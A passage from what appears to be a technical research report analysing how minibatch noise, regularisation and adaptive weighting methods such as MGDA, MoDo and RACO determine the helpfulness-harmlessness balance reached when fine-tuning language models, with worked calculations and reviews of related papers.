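2. Noise pulls the average weight towards N2/(N1 + N2), which gives λ = (2(1 + s) + N2)/(4 + N1 + N2).
3. The combined gradient is then no longer zero on average. It moves the model along the front, which changes the exact weight.
4. The movement stops only where the exact weight equals N2/(N1 + N2).

That point is

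s* = (N2 − N1)/(N1 + N2),

and the distance to it falls to 37% of its value every (4 + N1 + N2)/(α(N1 + N2)) steps, a period called the time constant.

Because the helpfulness gradient is noisier (N1 = 3, N2 = 1), the model drifts to s* = −0.5, which favours harmlessness. At α = 0.01, the time constant of this drift is 200 steps. Dividing both noise energies by 100, for instance by using batches 100 times as large, leaves s* unchanged but raises the time constant to 10,100 steps. The table gives the average position after 1,000 steps.

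| Start | Fixed weight 0.5 | Exact MGDA | N1 = 3, N2 = 1 | N1 = 0.03, N2 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.86 |

After 1,000 steps with strong noise, the balance depends on the noise ratio and hardly at all on the starting point. With weak noise, the model is still near its starting point by then, but a run of 50,000 steps would bring it close to −0.5 too.

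Minibatch MGDA therefore ends where fixed weighting with w = N2/(N1 + N2) would have ended, here w = 0.25, even though no developer chose that value. This happens because MGDA minimises the length of the measured combined gradient. The exact combined gradient can be zero at every point on the front, so only the noise there can be reduced. The average squared length of the measured gradient is 1.36 at s = 0.6 and 0.75 at s = −0.5, its lowest value on the front.

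As with the weights at a single step, repeated runs would not reveal this shift, because they all settle at nearly the same s. If the noise is Gaussian and fills 10,000 dimensions, runs that have settled at s* differ by less than 0.001 in s. Even if the noise energies vary by 12% from batch to batch, the standard deviation of s across runs is only about 0.003.

The scale of the losses still matters. Multiplying the helpfulness loss by 4 multiplies its noise energy by 16 and moves s* from −0.5 to −0.85, the same direction it moves with exact gradients.

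Larger batches reduce the drift in two ways. With batches ten times as large, a pass over a fixed dataset takes a tenth as many steps, and when noise is weak, each step adds a tenth as much drift. The total drift then falls by a factor of 100 at the same learning rate, or by a factor of 10 if the developer raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

Computing the weights from independent batches, as MoDo does, removes the drift on average. It also removes the only force pulling the model towards a particular point on the front. The final balance therefore still depends on the starting point, and random errors accumulate with no limit except the ends of the front.

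### Similar drift with a single loss

The closest published analysis of such drift appears to be *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers ordinary training with a single loss. It studies directions, found in many networks, in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss. In some networks, for instance, doubling the parameters of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. Exact gradient descent, in the limit of small steps, conserves a quantity that fixes the model's position along such a direction, just as exact MGDA conserves f1 − f2. With minibatches, noise moves the model to a single "noise equilibrium" that does not depend on where it started.

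*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) showed this earlier for the case where scaling one group of parameters up and another down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The 2024 paper extends the result to a broader family of symmetries and tests it on matrix factorisation, where a model learns two matrices whose product should fit the data. Training with noise ended where the theory predicted, an order of magnitude away from the solution that training with exact gradients reached from the same start.

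Ziyin and colleagues also separate two time scales. The loss falls at a rate that hardly depends on the noise, while the drift's speed is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If that ratio is small, most of the drift happens after the loss has nearly stopped falling. In the example, MGDA likewise moves quickly towards the front and slowly along it.

Drift in a flat direction leaves the single loss unchanged, while drift along a Pareto front trades helpfulness against harmlessness. Ziyin and colleagues trace their effect to finite step size, so a lower learning rate with proportionally longer training reduces it. In the MGDA example, the drift comes from biased weights, so only reducing the noise helps, and halving α while doubling the number of steps leaves the final position almost unchanged.

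*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) supports the general point that the number of passes over the data is a poor measure of how much the starting point still influences the model. In its single-loss experiments, the number of updates, the learning rate, the batch size and explicit weight decay determined how quickly that influence faded. To know which column of the table applies, a developer needs these same quantities and the noise energies of both goals.

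### Where the quadratic example may mislead

The example assumes quadratic losses, constant noise and plain gradient descent. The constant-noise assumption may matter most. In DPO, a pair's gradient shrinks as the model's preference for the better response grows, so the noise in a goal's gradient probably falls as the model improves on that goal. If each goal's noise energy stays equal to the squared length of its true gradient, the middle of the front is an unstable balance. A model that starts at s = 0.1 then drifts towards 1 and one that starts at −0.1 drifts towards −1, so noise magnifies a small initial lean instead of erasing it. Telling which case is closer to practice would require separate noise measurements for the two goals.

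Adam changes the speed of the drift because, near the front, it divides by gradient sizes that are mostly noise. Reducing the noise energies by a factor of 100 makes Adam's updates about ten times larger relative to the gradient. If noise spreads evenly over the parameters, the drift then slows by a factor of about 5, compared with 50 under plain gradient descent. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* found that Adam-family methods removed the influence of the initial parameter scale more readily than plain gradient descent. This is consistent with Adam's effect here, but the finding concerns a single loss.

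Many fine-tuning runs also stop before they reach the front, so their end point depends on the path and the stopping time as well. Very strong noise shortens the drift's time constant to about 1/α steps, which is how long the losses take to fall. The drift could therefore finish within an ordinary run at the noise levels estimated earlier for maths training, provided the run is long enough to make most of the available progress.

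### Moving along the front on purpose

Developers can replace accidental drift with a stated preference. Ye and Liu do this by adding a criterion F, such as the distance from a target pair of losses. At each step, their method finds the direction closest to the gradient of F that still improves every objective by a required amount. Once the squared length of MGDA's combined gradient falls below a threshold, the method drops that requirement and follows F alone, so the balance then depends on F.

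The analysis uses exact gradients, but with minibatches, noise inflates the squared length that is compared with the threshold. In the example with N1 = 3 and N2 = 1, the measured squared length averages at least 0.75 on the front, so a threshold of 0.1 would almost never trigger the final stage. The developer has to set the threshold above the noise level or first subtract an estimate of the noise from the measured squared length.

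Liu and Vicente instead maintain a list of points that do not dominate one another. They apply several minibatch steps to each point, then drop any point that another dominates. The final list approximates the whole front, and a person can choose from it. For language models, each point would be a separate model, so the compute needed would grow with the number of options.

### From a weight error to a change in behaviour

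A weight error of 0.02 sounds negligible, but its effect on behaviour depends on how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Developers usually do this with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its response probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model. Let r1 and r2 be the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the average of w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2 minus the penalty has a closed form:

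π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) · exp( (w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2)/β ).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this form for a single reward. They prove that when training pressure rises, the average of any behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, computed over the current model's responses. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty strength used here.) Differentiating with respect to the weight instead gives

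change in average r1 per unit of w = Cov(r1, r1 − r2)/β (own calculation).

Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across the trained model's responses to a prompt, with a correlation of −0.5, and β = 0.1. The covariance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the rate is 15. An error of 0.02 in the weight then raises the helpfulness reward by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the harmlessness reward by the same amount. With a correlation of +0.5, the shift would be 0.1 standard deviations, so the balance is three times as sensitive to the error when the goals conflict to this degree.

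The formula is also useful for adaptive methods, but only when runs converge and each reward objective includes the KL penalty. If a policy can take any form, each weight has exactly one optimal policy, and a Pareto-stationary policy is optimal for its own weight. Two MGDA runs that finish with different weights therefore differ in behaviour in the same way as two fixed-weight runs with those weights.

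Suppose a model can either answer a risky request, which earns a helpfulness reward of 1 and a harmlessness reward of 0, or refuse, which reverses them (own calculation). The reference model does each half the time. With β = 0.1 and equal weights, the trained model still answers 50% of the time. An error that raises the helpfulness weight w by 0.02 increases this to 60%. If the model already answers 99% of the time, the same error adds only 0.3 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues derive the same pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, where training has almost no effect if the model is already confident of its response.

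Weight errors therefore matter most for borderline requests, such as the one about igniting pyrogen. A safety test made up of blatantly harmful requests could miss a shift in the balance. Larger weight errors can almost completely determine whether the model answers. If noise moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, as the drift does in the quadratic example, the probability of answering would fall from 50% to 0.7%.

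The theory assumes an optimal policy, which real training only approximates. Still, Shapira and colleagues found across several models and datasets that the difference in reward between sycophantic and corrective responses predicted which way behaviour moved. Their experiments varied the reward rather than the weight on a second goal, so they support the general mechanism more than the specific figure of 15.

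### Why the shape of the front matters

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes fixed weighting geometrically. On a plot of one goal against the other, the weights set the slope of a straight line. As the line slides across the plot, the last attainable outcome it touches is the one that fixed weighting selects. A small change in the weights tilts the line slightly. This barely moves the selected outcome where the boundary of the attainable outcomes is sharply curved, but can move it a long way where the boundary is nearly straight.

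If the front is the curve f2 = φ(f1), the helpfulness loss at the contact point changes with the weight at the rate

−1 / ( (1 − w)² φ″(f1) ),

where φ″ measures the curvature (own calculation). Halving the curvature doubles the effect of a weight error. de Weck and Willcox warn in their MIT lecture notes that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced solutions, with many in some parts of the front and none in others. The front's shape also depends on the model being trained. Korshunova compares two problems with the same losses and optimiser in a blog post about tuning, and attributes the difference in how well a loss weight works to the model alone. A weight that gave a developer fine control over one model may give little control over its successor.

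Straight stretches of the trade-off curve are the extreme case. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) studies problems with a finite number of situations and actions. With two goals, the attainable outcomes in these problems form a polygon, and almost every weight selects a corner. Only one weight selects a given edge, and it fits every point on that edge equally well, so even the right weight gives an unpredictable policy.

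*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, without an added penalty, the best weighted reward is a piecewise-linear function of the weights, and the selected outcome can jump wherever two linear pieces meet. The paper's running example has two situations with two actions in each. A model that starts in the first situation gets total rewards of 6.5 and 8 on the two objectives when the weight on the first objective is between 0.17 and 0.5, and 12.5 and 2 when it is above 0.5 (own calculation from the paper's reward values). Changing the weight from 0.2 to 0.49 therefore has no effect on the rewards, while changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 nearly doubles the first reward and cuts the second by three quarters.

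Lu and colleagues remove the jumps by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which favours policies that mix their actions. This rounds the corners and bends the edges, so that each weight leads to one outcome. On simulated robot-control tasks, their method gave similar results across random seeds, while other weighted-sum methods were much less stable.

A KL penalty does the same for language models if it is strong enough. In the example of the risky request, the attainable averages lie on a straight line from always refusing to always answering. With β = 0.1, moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the probability of answering from 45% to 55%. With β = 0.01, the same change raises it from 12% to 88%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses that are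 best for the chosen weights and does worse under any weights that favour different responses.

Always returning the more likely of the two responses can bring back the jump between refusing and answering. The system then refuses every time when the probability of answering is 45%, and answers every time when it is 55%. Weighted sums can also miss Pareto-optimal actions again, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which no fixed weights find some of them.

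In MGDA, the exact λ reflects the slope of the front at the model's current position, so it stays constant along a straight stretch. Two runs can therefore log identical weights and still differ greatly in helpfulness. If the noise ratio N2/(N1 + N2) differs from that λ, the model keeps drifting in one direction until the slope changes, which may be at the far end of the stretch.

A developer can estimate this sensitivity from a single trained model. Ma, Du and Matusik (2020), in *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning*, use a result that Hillermeier published in 2001 to find directions that lead along the Pareto set. For two goals, it implies that a small change Δw in the weight moves the optimal parameters by

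H⁻¹(g2 − g1)·Δw,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss, provided that H has an inverse (own calculation). Multiplying this movement by g1 gives the change in the helpfulness loss. The matrix itself would be far too large to store, but Ma and colleagues need only its products with vectors, and about 50 iterations were usually enough for useful directions in networks with up to millions of parameters. They also note that early stopping leaves most trained networks slightly short of a Pareto-stationary point, so they correct the gradients before making the calculation. Applying the method to a language model would take much more computation, and noise in the measured gradients would affect the estimate too.

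## Can regularisation make the balance reproducible, and at what price?

Under MGDA, the starting model and the noise determine the final balance because nothing pulls the weights toward a particular value. Adding a penalty on uneven weights makes the weights unique and steadier, and it lets training return to the same balance after an error. However, fixed weighting would reach that balance at the penalty's default weights, so the developer loses most of the adaptation. Methods that remove the noise bias without a penalty keep the adaptation but leave the final balance undetermined.

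### What the penalty does to a single step

Regularised MGDA uses the λ that minimises

‖λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2‖² + ρ(λ² + (1 − λ)²).

The added term is smallest at λ = ½ and grows as the weights become more uneven. Chen and colleagues include it to keep the weights from straying too far from equal, and *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* adds it to make the solution unique. Expanding the square and setting the slope in λ to zero gives

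λ = (ρ + (g2 − g1)·g2) / (‖g1 − g2‖² + 2ρ),

with clipping to the range from 0 to 1 as before (own calculation). The λ² coefficient is now ‖g1 − g2‖² + 2ρ, which is positive even when the gradients are equal, so there is always exactly one solution. The formula is a weighted average of MGDA's unclipped λ and ½, in the proportions ‖g1 − g2‖² to 2ρ. As ρ grows, λ tends to ½.

The penalty also limits how far an error can move the weights. In the earlier stability bound, μ² becomes μ² + ρ:

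‖λ − λ′‖ ≤ ‖K − K′‖/(μ² + ρ) (own calculation).

The penalty helps most where the weights were least determined. For two gradients of length 1 that are 10 degrees apart, errors of 1% moved λ from ½ to 1. With ρ = 0.1, the same errors move it only to 0.59. In the example with conciseness as a third goal, where an error of 0.001 completely changed the weights, ρ = 0.1 keeps all three weights within 0.01 of one third. For gradients of lengths 1 and 2 that are 120 degrees apart, where the weights were already stable, this penalty lowers λ only from 0.714 to 0.708 (own calculation).

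The strength of the penalty depends on the size of ρ relative to the squared gradient lengths, so it changes with the scale of the losses. Multiplying both losses by 10 makes the same ρ a hundred times weaker. The penalty also becomes stronger as the gradients shrink during training.

A penalised step may also fail to improve one of the two goals. Chen and colleagues prove that a small step against the penalised combined gradient d lowers every loss at a rate of at least ‖d‖² − ρ. This bound can be negative, in which case it allows a loss to rise. For example, if the helpfulness gradient has length 1, the harmlessness gradient has length 3 and the angle between them is 120 degrees, any ρ above 13.5 brings the weights close enough to equal that the helpfulness loss rises (own calculation).

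### Noise is already a penalty

Minibatch MGDA minimises the squared length of a noisy combined gradient. If the two goals use independent batches, the average of that squared length is

‖λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2‖² + N1·λ² + N2·(1 − λ)².

When both noise energies equal N, the noise terms are identical to a penalty with ρ = N (own calculation). In high dimensions, where the measured lengths hardly vary between batches, exact gradients with ρ = 25 therefore give the same weight as unpenalised gradients that each have a noise energy of 25. In the 120-degree example, that weight is 0.53. Sampling noise thus regularises a minibatch method that has no explicit penalty, and the batch size and the data determine how strongly.

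When the noise energies differ, the hidden penalty pulls λ towards N2/(N1 + N2) instead of ½. An explicit penalty adds to the hidden one but does not cancel it. The table shows λ in the 120-degree example (own calculation).

| ρ | Exact gradients | N1 = 40, N2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A penalty strong enough to suppress the effect of the noise also suppresses the gradients' influence on the weight. At ρ = 100, the bias has fallen from 0.45 to 0.06, but the exact weight has moved almost all the way to ½.

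### Any penalty changes the destination

Even a weak penalty can change where a training run ends. With exact gradients, training stops only where the combined gradient is zero. If the two gradients are opposite and nonzero, the only λ that makes it zero is MGDA's unpenalised weight. The penalised weight is a weighted average of that value and ½, so the two agree only if both are ½. For any ρ above zero, a penalised run that converges to a point with nonzero gradients therefore ends where g1 + g2 = 0, which is also where equal fixed weighting can stop (own calculation). The value of ρ affects how fast the model gets there and by what route.

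In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, s was the model's position on the front, from −1 (all harmlessness) to 1 (all helpfulness). The penalty pulls s towards 0 with a time constant of (2 + ρ)/(αρ) steps. The table shows the average position after 1,000 steps starting from s = 0.6, with learning rate α = 0.01 and noise spread over many dimensions (own calculation).

| ρ | No noise | N1 = 0.03, N2 = 0.01 | N1 = 3, N2 = 1 |
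|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Noise moves the end point of training to that of fixed weighting with w = (N2 + ρ)/(N1 + N2 + 2ρ), so ρ has to be well above the noise energies before the default determines the result. In the last column, the results with ρ = 0 and ρ = 10 would both repeat closely across seeds, but the first comes from the noise ratio and the second from the developer's penalty.

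Under exact MGDA, random errors in λ make s wander further the longer training lasts. The penalty limits this scatter: with the same errors, the standard deviation of s stays at about 0.10 for ρ = 0.1 and at 0.04 for ρ = 1, however long training lasts (own calculation).

Regularisation also reverses the effect of loss scale in long runs. Multiplying the helpfulness loss by 4 moved exact MGDA away from helpfulness, but a penalised run that goes on long enough ends at s = 0.6, further towards helpfulness, as equal fixed weighting does. A short run and a long run with the same settings could therefore move in opposite directions when the loss is rescaled (own calculation).

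### Removing the bias instead

Three published methods attack the noise bias itself. They differ in how they obtain better estimates of the gradients or of their inner products.

Liu and Vicente use minibatch MGDA unchanged but enlarge the batch as training proceeds. Their convergence proof requires the average gradient error to shrink in proportion to the step size, so the batch must grow with the inverse square of the step size. For example, the batch grows in proportion to t if the step size at step t is proportional to 1/√t, and in proportion to t² if the step size is proportional to 1/t.

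For non-convex losses and batches that grow in proportion to t, the best proven rate improved sharply in 2026. Let R be the squared length of MGDA's combined gradient, computed on all the training data, so that R is zero at a Pareto-stationary point. Chen and colleagues had shown that R falls at least about as fast as T^(−1/4) after T steps. Chen, the lead author of that analysis, proved that with two goals and a constant step size α, the average of R over the run is at most

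8Δ/(αT) + 8σ²(1 + ln T)/(bT).

Here Δ is how far one of the losses starts above its lowest possible value, σ² is an upper bound on the noise energy of a single example, and step t uses at least b·t examples. Increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 10,000 divides the second term by 7.7 and the earlier bound by 1.8 (own calculation).

The older proof compared the direction computed from a minibatch with the exact direction, and that direction is only Hölder continuous, so a small gradient error could count for a lot. The new proof avoids the comparison:

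1. The minibatch direction lowers every loss as measured on the minibatch.
2. Replacing the measured gradients with the true ones costs at most a term in the squared error.
3. The length of the exact combined gradient differs from the measured length by no more than the error, because the length is Lipschitz.
4. Adding up all the steps, the total decrease in a loss cannot exceed Δ, and the squared errors shrink as the batches grow.

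ChatGPT 5.4 found this argument when Chen asked it to complete the solutions to homework for a graduate course. The argument differed from the published proof, and Chen then checked, corrected and reorganised it. Chen also examined six student submissions, and one, written with the help of Gemini Pro, contained a correct proof of the same rate.

The new rate is expressed in steps, not examples. Since T steps use about bT²/2 examples, the bound falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples. If a batch starts at 64 pairs and grows by 64 at every step, it contains 64,000 pairs by step 1,000, and the run has used 32 million (own calculation). *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* objects that in reinforcement learning, such a schedule means collecting more sampled behaviour for each successive update.

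The theorem's guarantee also applies only to a model picked at random from the steps of the run, not to the last one. A developer who followed it literally would choose a checkpoint at random, which would add another source of variation in the balance.

**Running averages.** MoCo, the method from *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, keeps the batch size constant. Each step has three parts:

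1. For each goal, move a running average of the gradient a fraction β of the way towards the new minibatch gradient.
2. Use the averages in place of the gradients in the penalised MGDA problem, and take one small step of size γ towards its solution.
3. Update the model with the weighted sum of the averages.

If the model hardly moves while the average builds up, averaging multiplies the noise energy by β/(2 − β). In the 120-degree example with N1 = 40 and N2 = 10, averaging raises the exact solution without a penalty from λ = 0.26 to 0.57 at β = 0.1 and to 0.70 at β = 0.01 (own calculation). But a smaller β makes the average lag further behind the model, because it still contains gradients from about 1/β steps ago, so the model has to move slowly. Each goal also needs a stored vector as long as the full gradient, which takes a lot of memory for a large language model.

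Chen extended the new argument to a version of MoCo that solves the weight problem exactly and has no penalty. With a constant batch size, its average R falls as 1/√T, which is about as fast as with growing batches for the same amount of data. A variant called MoCo+ achieves a rate of about T^(−2/3). It evaluates every new batch at both the old and the new model and uses the difference to correct the lag, but this requires nearly twice as many gradient computations.

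**Two independent samples.** MoDo, from Chen and colleagues, removes the noise terms from the inner products by never multiplying an error by itself:

1. Draw two independent samples and compute both goals' gradients on each.
2. Estimate ‖g1‖² as the inner product of the helpfulness gradient from one sample with that from the other, and estimate the other inner products in the same way.
3. Use these estimates to move the weights a step of size γ towards the solution of the penalised problem.
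4. Update the model with the new weights and gradients from fresh samples.

The errors in the two samples are unrelated, so their product averages zero. If the true ‖g1‖² is 1 and each sample's gradient has a noise energy of 40, the usual estimate averages 41 and MoDo's averages 1. MoDo's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.4 if the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 13 and the estimate is often negative (own calculation). Updating the weights in small steps averages out these errors over time.

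All three methods weaken or remove the hidden penalty along with the bias. In the quadratic example with N1 = 3 and N2 = 1, a model trained with constant batch sizes moved from s = 0.6 to −0.49 in 1,000 steps. If the batch sizes grow in proportion to the step number, it ends at 0.53 (own calculation). This is closer to the result of exact MGDA, but the starting model again determines the balance. Liu and Vicente acknowledge that the user doesn't know in advance which point on the front the method will reach. They also observe that repeated runs from the same starting point end at different points, and their method for mapping the front relies on this variation.

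A developer who wants a reproducible balance from MoDo therefore needs the explicit penalty too. The combination works better than the explicit penalty alone, because without the hidden penalty, even a small ρ leads to the default on average. In the quadratic example, a small ρ leads to s = 0 at any noise ratio (own calculation).

### What happens when one training example changes

Results can vary with the training data as well as the random seed. Chen and colleagues study variation from the data through uniform stability, which compares two models trained with the same random draws on datasets of n examples that differ in only one. The training method is uniformly stable with constant ε if, for any such pair of datasets and any example, the expected squared distance between the gradients at the two models is at most ε².

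For non-convex losses, they prove that MoDo's ε² is at most proportional to T/n, and that no better rate holds in general. The upper bound follows from the fact that the two runs are identical until training draws the changed example. MoDo's basic version draws two examples per step, so with n = 10,000 and T = 1,000, it has an 18% chance of drawing the changed one. With two batches of 64 examples each, the chance is above 99.99%, and the argument no longer gives a useful guarantee (own calculation). The same is true of ordinary fine-tuning, which passes over the whole dataset at least once.

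When every loss is strongly convex, the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps, and the proof limits the distance between the two models themselves, so it covers movement along the front. But the proof requires γ to shrink in proportion to 1/T, with a constant so small that, without a penalty, λ changes by less than 0.05 over the entire run (own calculation). The guarantee therefore applies to a method that is close to fixed weighting.

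### Three errors that compete

The stability result is one part of a larger analysis, in which Chen and colleagues follow three errors as a rising γ takes MoDo from fixed weighting towards MGDA:

- The optimisation error is the length of the shortest combined gradient on the training data.
- The generalisation error is how much longer that combined gradient is on new data.
- The conflict-avoidance error is the squared distance between the average direction the method takes and the direction regularised MGDA would take at the same model.

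For non-convex losses and no penalty, their upper bounds are, up to constants,

optimisation: 1/√(αT) + √α + √γ

generalisation: √(T/n)

conflict avoidance: 1/(γT) + √(α/γ) + γ.

The table gives their values for T = 10,000 steps with all unknown constants set to 1, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful (own calculation). With a million examples, the generalisation bound is 0.10 in every row.

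| Weights | α | γ | Optimisation | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | no guarantee |
| Slow to adapt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Quick to adapt | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The method can follow MGDA's direction only if the weights adapt faster than the model moves, so γ must be much larger than α. But a large γ makes the weights noisier, and a small α slows the model down. More steps would compensate for the small α, but they raise the generalisation bound. With the best settings for each aim, the bound on the combined gradient's length on new data falls as n^(−1/6) if the method need not follow MGDA and as n^(−1/10) if it must. For strongly convex losses, the rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/6).

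Chen and colleagues also ran experiments, averaged over ten seeds, because a worse upper bound is weaker evidence than a worse result. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using three losses at once. Raising γ increased the optimisation error and brought the direction closer to MGDA's, and training for longer increased the generalisation error, as the theory predicts. But all three losses reward the correct digit, so we can learn little from the experiment about goals that conflict as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

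Under the 2026 result, the optimisation and conflict-avoidance bounds for growing batches now both fall quickly as training goes on. However, Chen and colleagues' generalisation bound is looser for growing batches than for MoDo, at T/√n instead of √(T/n). With a million examples, the growing-batch bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, whereas MoDo's reaches 1 after a million (own calculation, constants again set to 1).

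None of these quantities directly measures scatter along the front. In the one-parameter sketch, runs that end at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9 both have an optimisation error of zero. The conflict-avoidance error compares each model's direction with the right direction at that model's own position. It also averages over the random draws before measuring the distance, so errors that cancel across runs do not count. A method could do well on all three measures and still give one developer a cautious model and another a permissive one.

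### Anchoring to the user's weights

RACO ties the result to weights that a user chose, by limiting how far each step may depart from the user-weighted gradient g0. In the RACO paper, Chen and colleagues prove that any point the method settles at is a critical point of the user-weighted loss, meaning that its gradient is zero there. After T steps of size η, the smallest squared gradient of that loss, which they call L_w, is at most

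2L_w(θ0)/(η(1 − c²)T),

where θ0 is the starting model and c is the limit on the correction relative to the length of g0.

A correction shorter than g0 can never cancel it, so the step is zero only where g0 is zero. The proof works for any correction within the limit, including a badly chosen one, so errors in the correction weights cannot change the type of end point, provided that g0 is exact. They can still slow training. The bound requires 1.2 times as many steps as fixed weighting at c = 0.4, and 2.8 times as many at c = 0.8 (own calculation).

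The theorem assumes gradients that change smoothly, a small fixed step size and a c below 1. It doesn't account for sampling noise, although the algorithm draws a minibatch at every step. This omission is serious because noise in g0 can shift the end point as well as add random variation to it. At the optimum of the user-weighted loss, the true g0 is zero, so the measured g0 is all noise. The correction scales with the length of the measured g0, so it never fades out.

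The direction of the correction also shifts the balance. In an example with the two quadratic losses, a user's weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and c = 0.4, the two gradients come from independent batches, and each has a noise energy of 10 spread over many dimensions (own calculation). The measured g0 then consists mostly of noise from the helpfulness batch. The correction favours whichever gradient is underrepresented in g0, so it puts all its weight on harmlessness. Clipping lowers that weight to 0.2, but the next step rescales the correction to its full length. The run ends where fixed weighting with 0.61 on helpfulness would have ended, rather than at the user's 0.80. With batches a thousand times as large, the figure is 0.78.

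The calculation leaves out Adam and assumes equal noise in the two goals, so the size of the shift in a real model could be quite different. It is consistent with the overshoot that led Chen and colleagues to add clipping. A developer cannot assume that training with an anchored method delivers the user's weights until there is a convergence theorem for these methods that accounts for noise in g0.

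### Is the default worth returning to?

A sceptic could say that regularisation makes the balance reproducible only by suppressing adaptation. A strongly penalised method reproduces the default balance because it hardly responds to anything else, and with exact gradients even a weak penalty eventually leads to the same balance. Fixed weighting reaches that balance with one combined gradient per step and no extra memory.

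The path that training takes can affect where it ends up. In the two-loss example where fixed weighting got stuck from some starting points, Chen and colleagues found that MoDo with a carefully tuned γ reached the front, at a point that also did well on new data. A neural network's losses have many stationary points, and a method that adapts early and returns to the default later might find a better one. Nobody has shown that this happens for helpfulness and harmlessness.

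The stronger reply is that people can at least state and dispute a default. A developer who wants a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness can centre the penalty there by replacing it with 2ρ(λ − 0.7)². In the quadratic example with ρ = 10, N1 = 3 and N2 = 1, minibatch MGDA then ends at an effective weight of 0.63, and with MoDo's independent samples it ends at 0.70 on average (own calculation). Unregularised MGDA has no setting that lets the developer specify this weight.

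This reply holds only if someone chose the default for its effects. Equal weights are the usual default because they are symmetrical, but that symmetry depends on the units of the losses. If a developer accepts ρ and equal weights from a software library, the balance is reproducible but nobody chose it, much as nobody chose the noise ratio. To choose the default deliberately, the developer has to train models at several values, compare how they answer borderline requests, and pick a value.

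## What happens when adaptive training is repeated?

Most evidence from repeated runs comes from multi-task learning, where developers train one network on several tasks at once, such as translating into two languages. In the translation experiments, adaptive methods reached balances that fixed weighting could also reach, and the choice of learning rate affected performance far more than the seed did. There is much less evidence on helpfulness and harmlessness. The GAPO paper gives one result per method, so it can't show whether a second run would reach the same balance.

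### Three hundred starting points

Exact MGDA should end at different points on the Pareto front when it starts from different models. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) ran a relevant experiment in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, although they mainly studied whether fixed weights can reach every point on the front. They trained a linear network to predict the torque of three robot arms from position, velocity and acceleration. The network had a single hidden unit, so the three tasks competed for one shared feature.

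Hu and colleagues computed the best model for each of 100,000 random sets of fixed weights. These models clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network predicts one or two arms well and the rest poorly. MGDA and MGDA-UB, a variant that needs less computation, found models in the middle. To check that this didn't depend on a favorable starting point, they ran each method from 300 seeds. They dropped every solution with an error above 1 on any arm, "for clearer presentation", which left 198 solutions for MGDA and 240 for MGDA-UB. Most of these lay in the interior of the front.

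The filter removed a third of the MGDA runs and a fifth of the MGDA-UB runs. Because the data were standardised, a model that always predicts the average torque has an error of 1. If a model has a larger error than that on one arm, setting that arm's output layer to zero would improve it there without affecting the other arms. None of the removed models had therefore reached the Pareto front (own calculation). Dropping them is reasonable in a study of which balances MGDA can reach, but a developer planning a single run also needs to know that a third of the MGDA runs failed.

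The spread among the remaining runs is hard to use because the paper shows it only as a plot. Two runs can both lie in the interior of the front and still differ considerably in how well they predict each arm. Every step also used all the data, so the seed changed only the starting model and the experiment had no sampling noise.

MGDA's advantage over fixed weights may not carry over to two goals. Hu and colleagues prove a condition under which fixed weights reach the whole Pareto front in the linear networks they study, and this condition can fail only with three or more tasks. With only helpfulness and harmlessness, fixed weights could therefore reach every balance on the front in such a network. Even with three tasks, choosing at random between two fixed-weight models for each prediction could give lower average error than MGDA's solutions. Language models are not linear, so neither result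 establishes what happens in them.

### Where adaptive methods end up

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared adaptive and fixed weighting on a larger scale. They trained networks with 120 million parameters to translate from English into both French and Chinese. To trace the front for fixed weighting, they trained 54 models, trying six learning rates for each of nine shares of French examples between 10% and 90%. They then trained MGDA, PCGrad and several other adaptive methods with the same batch size and number of training steps.

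Every adaptive method ended on the trade-off front found with fixed weights, but at different points, so the ranking of the methods depended on how much each language counted toward the score. MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm, a method that adjusts the weights to even out gradient lengths, when French made up 90% of the score, but lost to both when the languages counted equally. A developer who chose between these methods on technical grounds would also have chosen how much French quality to give up for Chinese.

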